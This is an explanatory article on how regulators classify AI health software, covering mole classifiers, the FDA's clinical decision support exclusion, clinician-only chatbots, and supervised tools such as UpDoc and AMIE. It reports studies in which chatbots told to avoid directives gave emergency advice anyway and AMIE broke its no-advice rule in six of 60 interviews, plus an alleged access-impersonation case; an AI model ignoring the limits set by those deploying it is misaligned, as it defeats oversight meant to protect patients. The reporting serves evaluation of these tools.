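In Australia, the class of an app used by a supervised patient depends on what the app shows the patient. If it sends its analysis only to the dermatologist, who makes the diagnosis, it is probably in class IIb. If the patient reads "likely melanoma" first, the app has given a screening result to a layperson, and the dermatologist's later check may not be enough to keep it in class IIb.

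The EU entries are uncertain for a different reason. Under the MDCG's table, a dermatologist's aid that only guides the next step would be in class IIb. But RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* reports that the MDCG's published revision puts melanoma-detection software that controls a laser scanner in class III, because the software's purpose is cancer diagnosis. A dermatologist could plausibly use such a scanner, but the example does not identify the user.

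In the US, the dermatologist's version is placed in class II only if the FDA finds it equivalent to the devices in the order. Those devices measure electrical impedance or take images at several wavelengths of light, so the maker of a program that uses ordinary photographs would have to show that the difference raises no new safety questions. No authorised device matches the two patient versions, so their maker could seek full approval in class III or ask the FDA to create a new device type in a lower class, as it did for DermaSensor.

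### What a higher class demands

In the EU, the makers of most class I software assess their own products. For class IIa and above, a *notified body* (an independent organisation that checks devices against the regulation) must take part before the product can carry the CE mark required for sale. The MDCG states that the notified body's involvement grows with the class. In Australia, the class sets the minimum assessment a manufacturer must complete, or the equivalent evidence it must hold from an overseas regulator, before the product can join the register.

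In the United States, according to the FDA's order, a class III device generally needs premarket approval, for which the maker submits a full account of its manufacturing methods and facilities. The FDA often inspects the factory before approving the device, and the maker must later file annual reports and seek approval for many changes. Class II devices of this type need only a premarket notification, which usually takes less time to review.

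The maker of a Class II skin-lesion analyser must still test it across ages, body sites and skin types, and show that the intended users can operate it safely. The FDA may also require a study after the product goes on sale. It expects the study to enrol its first patient within six months of agreeing the plan, half its patients within two years and all within three.

For a lay version, the studies themselves may be a bigger obstacle than the class. The order requires representative users to select the lesions for testing, which means dermatologists for a dermatologist's device. Suppose the FDA applied the same principle to the public version of the mole classifier, and the maker wanted 100 melanomas in order to measure sensitivity. In the earlier example, one in ten of the moles that dermatologists suspected was a melanoma, against one in a thousand of those that the public photographed:

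100 ÷ 0.1 = 1,000 moles chosen by dermatologists

100 ÷ 0.001 = 100,000 moles chosen by the public

The maker would also have to establish the correct diagnosis for each mole. The FDA's advisers generally preferred laboratory examination of removed tissue, but few people would agree to have an apparently harmless mole cut out for a study. Some advisers would accept expert consensus for certain benign lesions, which would make the larger study more feasible. Including known melanomas would also reduce the number of moles needed, though the results would then apply less well to the moles that people choose to photograph at home.

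These requirements make it harder to offer software to patients, but they do not forbid it. The TGA's example of a class III product is a consumer app for checking moles, and that class would not stop its maker from selling it to the public once it was on the register. A lower class does not by itself make a product available to the public. The FDA's order moved the dermatologists' devices to a lower class but kept them prescription-only.

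The cost of testing 100,000 moles could still deter companies, which might help explain why the FDA had authorised no skin app for lay users by March 2026. The order does not show whether companies had applied and failed or had never applied.

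## Clinician-only access

In the United States, restricting a tool to clinicians can lower its risk class or, for some *clinical decision support*, exclude it from device law entirely. Clinical decision support is software that gives information or recommendations to help with a decision about a patient's care. Congress created this exclusion in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and it is now in section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act.

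### Who counts, and what the limit restricts

The FDA's non-binding guidance on the exclusion, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), defines health care professionals broadly, as anyone who holds a licence, registration or certificate to provide care from a state, a territory or a similar authority. Its examples include physicians and dentists, but also licensed practical nurses, clinical social workers, speech-language pathologists and technologists.

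Companies define eligible users differently from the FDA. The FDA counts physical therapists as health care professionals, but OpenAI's list of four eligible professions does not include them. OpenEvidence is more generous to medical students, who can sign up with proof of their status before they are licensed to practise, according to the library of UMass Chan Medical School.

"Clinician-only" could mean that only a clinician may operate the tool, see its output or act on it. The statute does not directly restrict any of these. Its test is the maker's purpose, which must be to give recommendations to a health care professional. The FDA's examples of software it does not regulate include a program that helps a clinician assemble discharge papers, which the patient then takes home and follows. Another example is a program that estimates the risk of death after a lung transplant. It is meant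 to support "shared decision-making", so the patient will presumably hear the figure.

The restriction therefore falls on who receives the recommendation first. The professional then decides what to pass on to the patient.

### The four criteria

Software must meet all four of the statute's criteria to escape device law:

1. Its purpose does not include acquiring, processing or analysing medical images, signals from in vitro diagnostics, or the signals and patterns that sensors such as heart monitors produce.
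2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It is intended to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that he or she does not rely primarily on them.

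The first two criteria sort software by its inputs, and the boundary can depend on how often someone takes a measurement. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information, but the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor as a pattern. It concedes that the two lie on a continuum.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by identifying the intended professional and patients, listing the inputs, describing in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, and flagging data missing for the individual patient. One of its examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and gives doctors a summary of its performance. The program is still a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it used, whether the developer tested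 it on independent data or which variables mattered most.

None of the criteria concerns the severity of the disease. The FDA's examples of unregulated software include a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs for a patient's cancer by the outcomes reported in clinical studies. The IMDRF's grid would probably put this program in category III, since cancer is often life-threatening and the ranking guides the next treatment. The US exclusion exempts it from FDA review as long as an oncologist has the time and training to assess the studies behind it.

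### Why patients and images fall outside

Software that gives the same recommendations to patients or carers cannot meet the third criterion, which requires the recipient to be a health care professional, and it fails the fourth for the same reason. The FDA's example is a calculator that helps a person with diabetes choose an insulin dose before a meal. It is a device because it is not for a professional and because the decision is urgent.

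The exclusion relies on someone who can check the reasoning, and most patients are less able than a doctor to judge whether a clinical trial supports a recommendation. This argument is weaker when the software is simple. Many patients could read the leaflets to check a warning that two of their medicines interact. The FDA once seemed open to that view. According to the law firm Covington, earlier drafts of the guidance proposed not enforcing device rules for some consumer-facing decision support, but the agency dropped the proposal from the final version in 2022 and did not restore it in 2026. Under other policies, the agency still does not enforce device rules for some low-risk patient software, so software that legally counts as a device is not always reviewed.

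Software that analyses medical images is outside the exclusion, regardless of who uses it. The FDA notes that it has regulated such products for many years, and it counts a picture taken for another reason as a medical image once software analyses it for a medical purpose. A holiday photo showing a mole would count as a medical image if software assessed the mole. Image analysis software that lists several possible diagnoses is still outside the exclusion, because the first criterion concerns the software's input.

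One possible rationale for the image rule is that a doctor can read a cited guideline but cannot retrace how a program turned pixels into a probability. Yet a dermatologist can look at the mole herself, which may be a better check on the program's output than skimming the trials behind a ranking of drugs. The image rule is easier to apply than a test of whether a doctor could catch an error, but the two can give different results.

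The mole classifier is therefore a device even in a dermatologist's hands. A program that worked from her written description of the mole might not be:

| Software | Within the exclusion? |
|---|---|
| Analyses a photograph of a mole for a dermatologist | No, because it analyses an image |
| Suggests next steps to a dermatologist from her typed description of a mole | Possibly, if she can review the basis |
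| Suggests next steps to a patient from his own typed description | No, because the recipient is not a professional |
| Warns a doctor that a patient may be having a stroke, using typed findings | No, because the decision is urgent |

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued revised guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a lightly corrected version on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, software generally had to offer a professional a list of options, because a single specific answer counted as a directive and made the software a device. Covington reports that developers found this hard to apply when only one option made clinical sense.

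The FDA still considers software that gives a single directive to fail the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency now exercises *enforcement discretion*, meaning it does not intend to enforce the device rules. One of its examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the same program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA would regulate it.

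Such software is still legally a device. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a commentary on an FDA law blog, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out that the agency could later withdraw its enforcement discretion more easily than it could reverse a reinterpretation of the statute.

The FDA did not define "clinically appropriate", and in practice the software may have to determine what qualifies. In another of the FDA's examples, a program usually gives a doctor several possible diagnoses but may give only one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". An overconfident program would rate the alternatives as improbable too often and omit them in the cases where the doctor most needed to see them.

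The agency also relaxed its position on risk scores, which the 2022 guidance had treated as device outputs. Enforcement discretion now covers a program that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but not one that uses the same inputs to predict a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours. The FDA gives no cut-off between the two time frames, although it accepts a 90-day estimate in its lung-transplant example.

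The 2026 guidance still excludes time-critical software, as the 2022 guidance did, but mainly under the fourth criterion instead of the third. The FDA reasons that a professional in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and that urgency increases automation bias. Software that raises an alarm for sepsis or advises whether to transfer a stroke patient is still a device, even if only doctors see it.

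The FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a way to promote innovation in AI, but the guidance mentions AI only as one of the methods a maker might describe to users. Covington notes that the guidance leaves open how the agency will regulate chatbots for clinicians.

### Professional judgment in place of premarket evidence

Suppose a company has a program that suggests diagnoses from typed symptoms and laboratory results. If the company offers it to patients, the program is a device, and the company must submit evidence to the FDA unless another of the agency's policies exempts it. If the company offers it only to doctors, for decisions that are not urgent, it may not need to submit anything. The program is equally accurate in both cases, but in the second the doctor's judgment replaces the evidence the FDA would have examined before the product went on sale.

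None of the four criteria sets a minimum accuracy. The FDA recommends that makers describe their validation studies so that professionals can assess the software's performance, but it does not check the studies first. The test depends so much on disclosure that the mammogram program's developer could bring it within the exclusion by explaining the data and key variables better, even if the program's recommendations did not improve.

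Congress kept two safeguards. The exclusion does not cover software that meets the statutory test for class III. The government can also bring a particular software function back under device law, after notice and a comment period, if it finds the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

One argument for the exclusion is that doctors already rely on textbooks, journals and colleagues without the FDA approving each one, and software that shows its sources is similar. This comparison holds only if doctors check the sources. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses may endanger patients if nobody has properly validated them.

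FDA review also seldom shows that a device improves patients' health. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises an analysis of 1,357 AI-enabled devices that the agency had authorised. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three by outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission. A maker that uses the exclusion therefore mostly avoids an outside check of accuracy and labelling, like the one DermaSensor went through.

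The remaining evidence is largely the company's own testing. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians in April 2026, its physician advisers tried the product in 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. About one response in 250 did not get that rating. The figure gives little indication of how serious those errors were, or whether a busy doctor outside the test would have noticed them.

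The exclusion applies only in the US. The EU's Rule 11 makes no exception for software that professionals use. In April 2026 OpenEvidence withdrew its app from the UK and the EU, citing "regulatory uncertainty regarding the treatment of AI systems" in a notice to users, as reported in Telehealth and Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*.

### Whether chatbots stay within the criteria

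The exclusion suits software with a fixed function. A chatbot can answer a question about diet and then one about a cardiac arrest, and only the first answer would fit the criteria. *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a general chatbot within those criteria.

The researchers used 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3. They told each model in a prompt that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office and that the FDA had not authorised it. The prompt also told it to support the professional's judgment and avoid specific directives, especially in emergencies. The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care, and next on one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), stroke or opioid overdose. Finally, they sent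 a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do.

They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model, then repeated the experiment with a longer prompt containing 48 examples from the FDA's 2022 guidance. The table gives the share of responses that amounted to device-like decision support.

| Request | GPT-4, short prompt | GPT-4, 48 examples | Llama-3, short prompt | Llama-3, 48 examples |
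|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

The preventive-care figures count only final responses. In four runs with the short prompt, Llama-3 began to give device-like advice and then replaced it with a refusal. The longer prompt made no overall difference in emergencies. Llama-3 complied with the intern's request about twice as often after seeing the examples. Each percentage is based on 25 responses, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

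"Device-like" is a legal description and does not mean the advice was bad. A model that did not recommend an ambulance would have stayed within the criteria, but the patient might have died. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate. That is hard to reconcile with their list of selected recommendations, in which Llama-3 advises aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, although aspirin treats neither condition.

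They also sorted the advice by who could follow it. Some of it required a trained clinician, such as advice to give intravenous antibiotics for sepsis or to prepare to put a breathing tube into a patient with anaphylaxis. But a bystander could call an ambulance, start chest compressions or give naloxone, which reverses an opioid overdose. Restricting all emergency output to clinicians would withhold the second kind of advice from the people most likely to be present. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman suggested regulating chatbots differently for clinicians and bystanders. He also criticised the FDA for assuming, without clear definitions or much evidence, that clinicians cannot review advice in an emergency.

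The study is a limited guide to current products. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. The 2026 guidance is more lenient about single recommendations, though not in emergencies, where most of the device-like advice appeared. The experiment also measured what the models produced, whereas the legal test is what the maker intends.

Weissman and colleagues attributed the chatbots' unregulated status to disclaimers that they are not for medical advice. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found such disclaimers in 26.3% of language models' answers to medical questions in 2022 and in 0.97% in 2025. A company can still put a disclaimer in its terms of use, but the FDA may also consider the product's design and advertising when it infers the product's intended use.

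OpenEvidence gives conflicting descriptions of its services. Its terms state that they are "in no way intended to serve as a diagnostic service", while its listing in Apple's app store offers "Clinical Decision Support for Healthcare Professionals". The two descriptions are compatible only if the support does not include diagnosis, which depends on what doctors ask and how the software replies.

### How companies check their users

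The checks now affect much of the profession. About two thirds of US doctors use OpenEvidence, according to *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026), an article in the Swedish business publication Realtid.

OpenEvidence requires a National Provider Identifier, which is weak proof of identity because the US government publishes these numbers in a public, searchable register. OpenAI's additional licence check is stronger, but licence records are often public too. Both checks depend on confirming that the applicant is the person in the record, and OpenAI's help page does not explain how its outside firm does this.

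After registration, the companies rely mostly on contracts. OpenEvidence forbids users to share their passwords and may suspend an account without notice if it sees suspicious behaviour. These terms would not stop a doctor's teenage son from using the app if his mother left it open on her phone.

There is little public evidence on how well the checks work. The Mayo Clinic Library reports that nobody can search OpenEvidence without an account, whereas UMass Chan's library says users can ask a limited number of questions without one. The rules may have changed between the two reports. In a 2025 lawsuit, OpenEvidence alleged that a competitor had impersonated a medical provider to gain access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medical AI Firm Suit Says Prompt-Stealing Hacks Stole Secrets* (2025). A judge dismissed the case that June, according to HealthExec's *Doximity and OpenEvidence sue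 each other*, so the allegation does not establish whether the check works.

Hospitals are also starting to control access. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that in December 2026 OpenEvidence began offering its tool free to whole hospital systems, built into their electronic health records. A hospital can identify its staff, which solves much of the identity problem, but it may give access by job instead of by licence. OpenAI's separate product for organisations, ChatGPT for Healthcare, is for administrators and researchers as well as clinicians.

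Limiting access to clinicians can keep out other people with good reasons to examine a tool. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes Michelle Kraft, a medical librarian who could not tell whether to recommend OpenEvidence because she could not access it. A librarian's job includes evaluating sources of medical evidence, and doctors who lack the time to test a tool might otherwise rely on her assessment.

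Restricting access to clinicians may also keep the better product from the people least able to spot an error. The model that powered ChatGPT for Clinicians at launch scored higher on OpenAI's own benchmark inside that workspace than outside it. But the benchmark consists of clinicians' tasks, so the result does not show that patients would get better answers from the restricted version.

### Reading an answer aloud

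Under the definition given earlier, a doctor may share a clinician-only tool's answer with a patient, provided that he reads and judges it first. For example, he may ask the tool whether a patient can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure medicine, judge the answer, and then read it aloud to her. A rule that kept patients from learning the output at all would also stop anyone from explaining a test result to them.

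If a doctor reads out each line as it appears, the patient hears the recommendation as soon as the doctor sees it. A professional is present and the account is valid, but the patient has lost the protection of clinician-only access because nobody has reviewed the basis for the recommendation. The law would probably treat the software no differently, because its maker intended the answer for a doctor who would check it.

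The position changes if the maker designs the tool to relay its output to patients. ChatGPT for Clinicians drafts instructions for patients but shows them to the clinician for review. A version that sent the same text straight to the patient's phone would be giving recommendations to a patient, even with a doctor's name at the top.

Reviewing a model's text before passing it on to patients takes work. Tang and Xie (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Models Into Patient Health Education*, interviewed 16 nurses at a Chinese blood-disease hospital who used a language model to help educate patients. The nurses found that it made giving information more efficient and consistent but required additional oversight. If a hospital counts on the time saved and leaves none for checking, limiting access to clinicians won't ensure that anyone reviews the text before patients receive it.

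### A nurse with a specialist's tool

If a ward nurse opens the program that ranks chemotherapy drugs, which its maker intended for oncologists, the third criterion does not exclude her, because she is a health care professional under the FDA's definition. The problem is the fourth criterion. The FDA expects the intended professional to be trained to assess the studies behind the ranking, and she may not be.

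One nurse's use does not change what the maker intended, so the program probably stays outside device law. If the company began promoting it to ward nurses, it would have to explain the basis for the program's output in terms they could evaluate, or the program could become a device. The Australian rule is stricter because it requires the professional who makes the diagnosis to have expertise in the disease.

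Account checks do little to separate specialists from other professionals. OpenAI's list would exclude the nurse unless she were a nurse practitioner, yet it includes pharmacists, who can then ask about brain surgery as freely as neurosurgeons can. Requiring a provider number is no more selective, because registered nurses and doctors in any specialty can get one.

That leaves state licensing law and the hospital's own rules. The nurse may read the ranking and use it to ask the oncologist a good question, but in most settings she may not prescribe the drug at the top of the list. In practice, her licence rather than the software restricts how she can act on the ranking.

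## Supervised patient use

Suppose a clinic gives its patients the mole classifier and tells them that a dermatologist supervises it. She might check every result before the patient sees it, look through the week's results on Friday, or hear nothing unless the app raises an alarm. All three count as supervised patient use, but they protect the patient to different degrees. Five questions separate these arrangements:

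1. Who sets the tool's limits? A clinician may set them for each patient, or the maker may set them for everyone.
2. What may the tool tell the patient? It may only ask questions, pass on instructions within a plan that a clinician has approved, or suggest a diagnosis.
3. When does a clinician see the output? She may see it before the patient does, afterwards, or only after an alert.
4. What triggers escalation, the handover of a case to a person? It could be a symptom, a measurement, the patient's request or a reviewer's judgment.
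5. Who answers for an error? It could be the clinician, the maker, the clinic or some combination of them.

The timing of review matters most when an error can do harm quickly. A dermatologist who reads Monday's results on Friday can still call back a patient whose melanoma the classifier missed, because the cancer rarely changes much in four days. A Friday review would be too late to help someone who took too much insulin on Monday. The timing can also change as a tool builds up a track record, as in Utah's prescription-renewal pilot.

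### UpDoc: a clinician sets the plan in advance

UpDoc is a phone app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Because an overdose is dangerous, clinicians usually adjust the dose in small steps (*titration*). The FDA cleared the app in December 2025, about 12 weeks after receiving the application. In a press release the following June, UpDoc (2026) described the app as the first cleared software device to use "patient-facing large language models", the kind of AI behind chatbots.

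The app is available only on prescription, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The clinician uses a web portal to choose the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the target range for blood sugar. At home, the patient types or speaks their readings, meals, symptoms and the doses they have taken, and the app tells them what to take next.

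The law firm Steptoe explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin dose. The algorithm is *deterministic*, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same dose, and it works only within the clinician's plan.

A summary attached to the clearance letter from the FDA (2025) describes the limits in more detail. By default, one adjustment can change the dose by at most 20%, though the clinician can set a different limit. The app may raise the dose every three to ten days, depending on the insulin, and may lower it daily. As an invented example, suppose a patient starts on 20 units and the app makes the largest default change each time:

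Four increases: 20 × 1.2⁴ ≈ 41 units

Three decreases: 20 × 0.8³ ≈ 10 units

At the shortest intervals, the dose could double in about 12 days or halve in three. Repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician. The main safeguard against repeated increases is the maximum dose she entered at the start, so a careless entry there could matter more than any of the language model's output.

The app is designed to record only whether a symptom is present, not to interpret it. A symptom that the treatment plan covers may change the dose or lock the app. Any other symptom locks the app, which then tells the patient to seek medical attention. UpDoc can also tell a patient with low blood sugar to eat something sweet. It therefore supports the treatment of a disease that a clinician has already diagnosed, but does not diagnose anything itself.

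### The evidence behind the clearance

UpDoc's maker did no clinical testing for its FDA application. The FDA compared the app with d-Nav, an insulin calculator it had already cleared, and found the two substantially equivalent. Both are prescription products that a clinician sets up and a patient uses at home. The main differences are that UpDoc also accepts speech and chat, records symptoms and can lock itself.

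The company submitted software and cybersecurity tests and a *human factors* study, which checks whether the intended users can operate a device safely. Patients and clinicians took part, and the FDA concluded that they could use UpDoc without errors that would compromise safety or treatment. The decision summary does not give the number of participants or an error rate for the spoken conversations.

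An error rate would be useful because fixed rules cannot correct a wrong input. If a patient says "seventy" and the software records "one hundred and seventy", the algorithm may raise a dose that it should have lowered. The clearance is reasonable evidence that UpDoc calculates doses much as an older device does. It is weaker evidence that talking to a language model is as safe as typing numbers on a keypad, and it does not show that patients' diabetes improves. UpDoc says in its press release that the platform follows a clinical trial its founders led at Stanford, but the evidence the FDA summarised did not include that trial.

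The FDA also approved a plan that lets the company make certain changes without a new application. These include raising the maximum dose a clinician can enter, redefining the symptoms the app recognises and adding rules for mealtime insulin. The company therefore keeps some control over the limits within which each clinician works. The dosing logic must stay deterministic, and updated software must pass every automated test.

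The press release describes software agents that complete tasks "autonomously" for clinicians. In the FDA's documents, this means the software adjusts insulin within a plan without asking the clinician to approve each dose. The clinician can review the record afterwards in the portal, and some events prompt her to act. The company also mentions help with ordering laboratory tests, which the clearance does not list as a use.

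### Guardrailed AMIE: a physician approves the advice

A tool that takes a new patient's history has no treatment plan to follow. Google's research system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) holds diagnostic conversations by text. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version that may question a patient but must withhold individual medical advice until a physician approves it. They defined such advice as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient, including tests, referrals and lifestyle changes.

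One language-model program interviews the patient, and another checks each reply before the patient sees it, rewriting it up to three times if it contains advice. A third program writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A primary care physician reads both alongside the full transcript and can edit the note and the message. She either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation, and can do this hours after the interview.

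The researchers tested the arrangement in 60 invented cases, which actors played by text. Each actor presented the same case to AMIE, to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. All three interviewers had to withhold advice and write a note and a message. Experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had conducted the interview, and other physicians rated the whole process.

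| Result | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Messages that the reviewing physician accepted, some after edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

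AMIE also asked about more of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each case, though it missed over a third of them. Clinicians do not normally interview patients under a ban on giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates them. Another limitation is that an AI program scored the diagnoses in the table, although physicians' ratings gave a similar result.

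AMIE broke the rule against giving advice in six of its 60 interviews, usually once per interview. The early-career physicians broke it almost three times as often, so the rule is not easy for people to follow either. Still, at AMIE's rate, a service that interviewed 1,000 patients a day would give about 100 of them advice that no physician had seen.

The physicians' review did not reliably improve the diagnoses. Their edits made AMIE's list of possible diagnoses better in about four cases and worse in 13. The expert raters judged the final decision appropriate in only half of AMIE's cases. Review may still be useful because a physician can stop a dangerous message, but these results count against assuming that a physician's approval makes the advice more accurate.

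Reviewing an AMIE interview took about 60% of the time physicians had needed for a complete text consultation in an earlier study. If the saving held in practice, a physician who could manage 30 such consultations in a day could review about 50 AMIE interviews. This would help a busy clinic but would not let one physician look after thousands of patients.

Delayed review also needs an exception for emergencies. The researchers' definition of advice, read literally, would cover telling a man with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance. The actors who played patients in the study could safely wait for a physician to open the file, but someone having a heart attack could not. In one case from the study, AMIE's note did not mention that the patient might need to go into hospital, so the reviewing physician would have had to recognise the urgency herself.

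### AMIE with real patients

The first trial of AMIE with real patients, reported in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), used a different kind of supervision. The trial recruited patients with urgent-care appointments at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and 100 of them completed a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before their visit. AMIE took a history and offered possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the clinician.

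AMIE could thus say things that the guardrailed version had to withhold, so a physician watched every conversation live over a video call. She had to interrupt if she saw a risk that the patient would harm himself or someone else, if the AI caused him serious distress, if she saw a potential for clinical harm, or if he asked to stop. Afterwards, she spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The clinician was to receive the transcript and a summary before the patient's later visit.

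The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but made remarks to three patients. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, another clarified when to seek emergency care, and another corrected AMIE's mistaken reference to a past operation as upcoming. The first two remarks concerned emergencies, for which a review some hours later might have come too late.

Even with no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could be as high as about 3%, or roughly one stop in 33 conversations. If stops occurred independently at a rate *p*, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A service with 3,000 conversations a day could therefore need as many as 90 stops a day.

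The patients were also at fairly low risk. Clinic staff had already decided that they did not need emergency care, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health complaints. Two patients still had to leave the study during their conversations, one for pregnancy and one for a mental health complaint, because they wanted to discuss something other than the complaint on file. A tool that relies on the stated reason for a visit to exclude dangerous cases will sometimes miss them.

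AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of the 98 cases that Brodeur and colleagues analysed. That diagnosis was in the top three in 75% of cases and ranked first in 56%. Physicians who did not know the source of each management plan rated AMIE's plans about as safe and appropriate as those of the clinic's staff, but less practical and less cost-effective. The researchers did not show AMIE's plans to the patients or their clinicians. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the conversations made care better or safer.

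The later check by a clinician was less reliable than the live one. In 16 of 60 survey responses, the clinician who saw the patient reported that they had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. A service that dropped the live supervisor and relied on this check would leave some patients with a list of possible diagnoses that no clinician had read.

| Question | UpDoc | Guardrailed AMIE | AMIE in Boston |
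|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits? | The prescribing clinician, for each patient | The researchers, for everyone | The researchers, for everyone |
| What may the tool tell the patient? | Doses and safety instructions within the plan | No individual advice before approval | Possible diagnoses and next steps to discuss |
| When does a clinician see the output? | Afterwards or on an alert | Before the patient does | Live, and usually again before the visit |
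| What triggers escalation? | Symptoms, blood sugar levels or repeated dose decreases | The reviewing physician's judgment | Four criteria for stopping the conversation |

In February 2026 Google announced a larger trial with Included Health, a US health care company. The trial would recruit patients across the country and compare the AI with standard practice, once an ethics board had approved the study (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*). A randomised comparison could show whether patients do better with the AI, which the Boston study could not.

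### When a prescribed tool becomes over-the-counter

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, about a hypothetical AI therapist. The prescription device is built on a language model and treats adults with major depressive disorder who are not in therapy (FDA, 2025). The example patient has refused a human therapist but is willing to try software. The agency then changed the scenario to remove the clinician in stages. The table shows these stages alongside the views recorded in the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

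| Version of the device | The clinician's part | What members wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribed for depression | Diagnoses the patient and prescribes the device | Trials that begin with clinician oversight, and a safety plan |
| Over-the-counter, for people with a diagnosis | Has diagnosed the patient at some point | Mild cases only, proof of diagnosis, long-term safety data |
| Over-the-counter, diagnoses and treats depression | None | Close agreement with clinicians' diagnoses, checks for other illnesses, a way to stop use |
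| Over-the-counter, diagnoses and treats several conditions | None | More layers of assessment and years of further research |

Even for the prescribed version, members did not think a prescription was enough supervision. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that they wanted a clinician to look first for physical causes of the symptoms, such as a metabolic condition, and to agree a plan with the patient in case he got worse. They also wanted the prescriber to receive information about how the patient used the device. The psychiatrist Wayne Goodman compared this with hearing from a therapist to whom he had referred someone. "I'm the one who wrote the prescription," he said (Craven, *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, 2025).

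Selling the device over the counter would remove that link to a prescriber. According to the FDA's transcript, Goodman would have considered over-the-counter sale only for mild depression, meaning a score below 10 on the standard PHQ-9 questionnaire. He doubted that patients' own answers could guarantee their depression was mild. Another member, Melissa Clarkson, pointed out that relatives might use an app on a shared phone, so the maker would need to show that it did not harm people without depression. Ray Dorsey wanted years of safety data from thousands of users.

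Some members looked for ways to keep a clinician involved without a prescription. Chevon Rariy suggested that a patient could buy the device and have the clinician who diagnosed him set it up. Jessica Jackson mentioned the US rules for pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that pharmacists sell without a prescription but only after checking the buyer's identity. Both ideas fall between the legal categories of prescription and over-the-counter. Under Rariy's proposal, a clinician could set limits for the patient, though nobody would necessarily read the conversations.

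Members disagreed about how hard it would be to test a device that also diagnosed depression. Ho, a computer scientist, thought diagnosis might be easier to assess than treatment, because researchers could compare the device with clinicians in a randomised trial. Goodman replied that depression has no biological test to settle who is right, and that experienced clinicians find the diagnosis difficult. The device would also have to rule out other explanations, such as thyroid disease.

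Ho's trial could be done fairly soon if the standard is agreement with clinicians. But a device could agree with a psychiatrist in most cases and still miss the few patients whose low mood came from a physical illness. Removing the clinician takes away examinations and tests as well as judgment. A chatbot that only talks can't order a blood test for thyroid disease, so it would have to send the patient to someone who can, such as a prescriber.

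The case for wider access is that many people with depression get no adequate treatment. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, warned the committee against prescription-only rules. In his team's randomised trial, Therabot users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved. But staff monitored every message in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial is evidence for closely supervised use and does not establish what would happen without supervision.

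The members considered all three over-the-counter versions much riskier than the prescribed one. Their advice does not bind the FDA, which had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition by the time of the meeting.

### Who answers for an error

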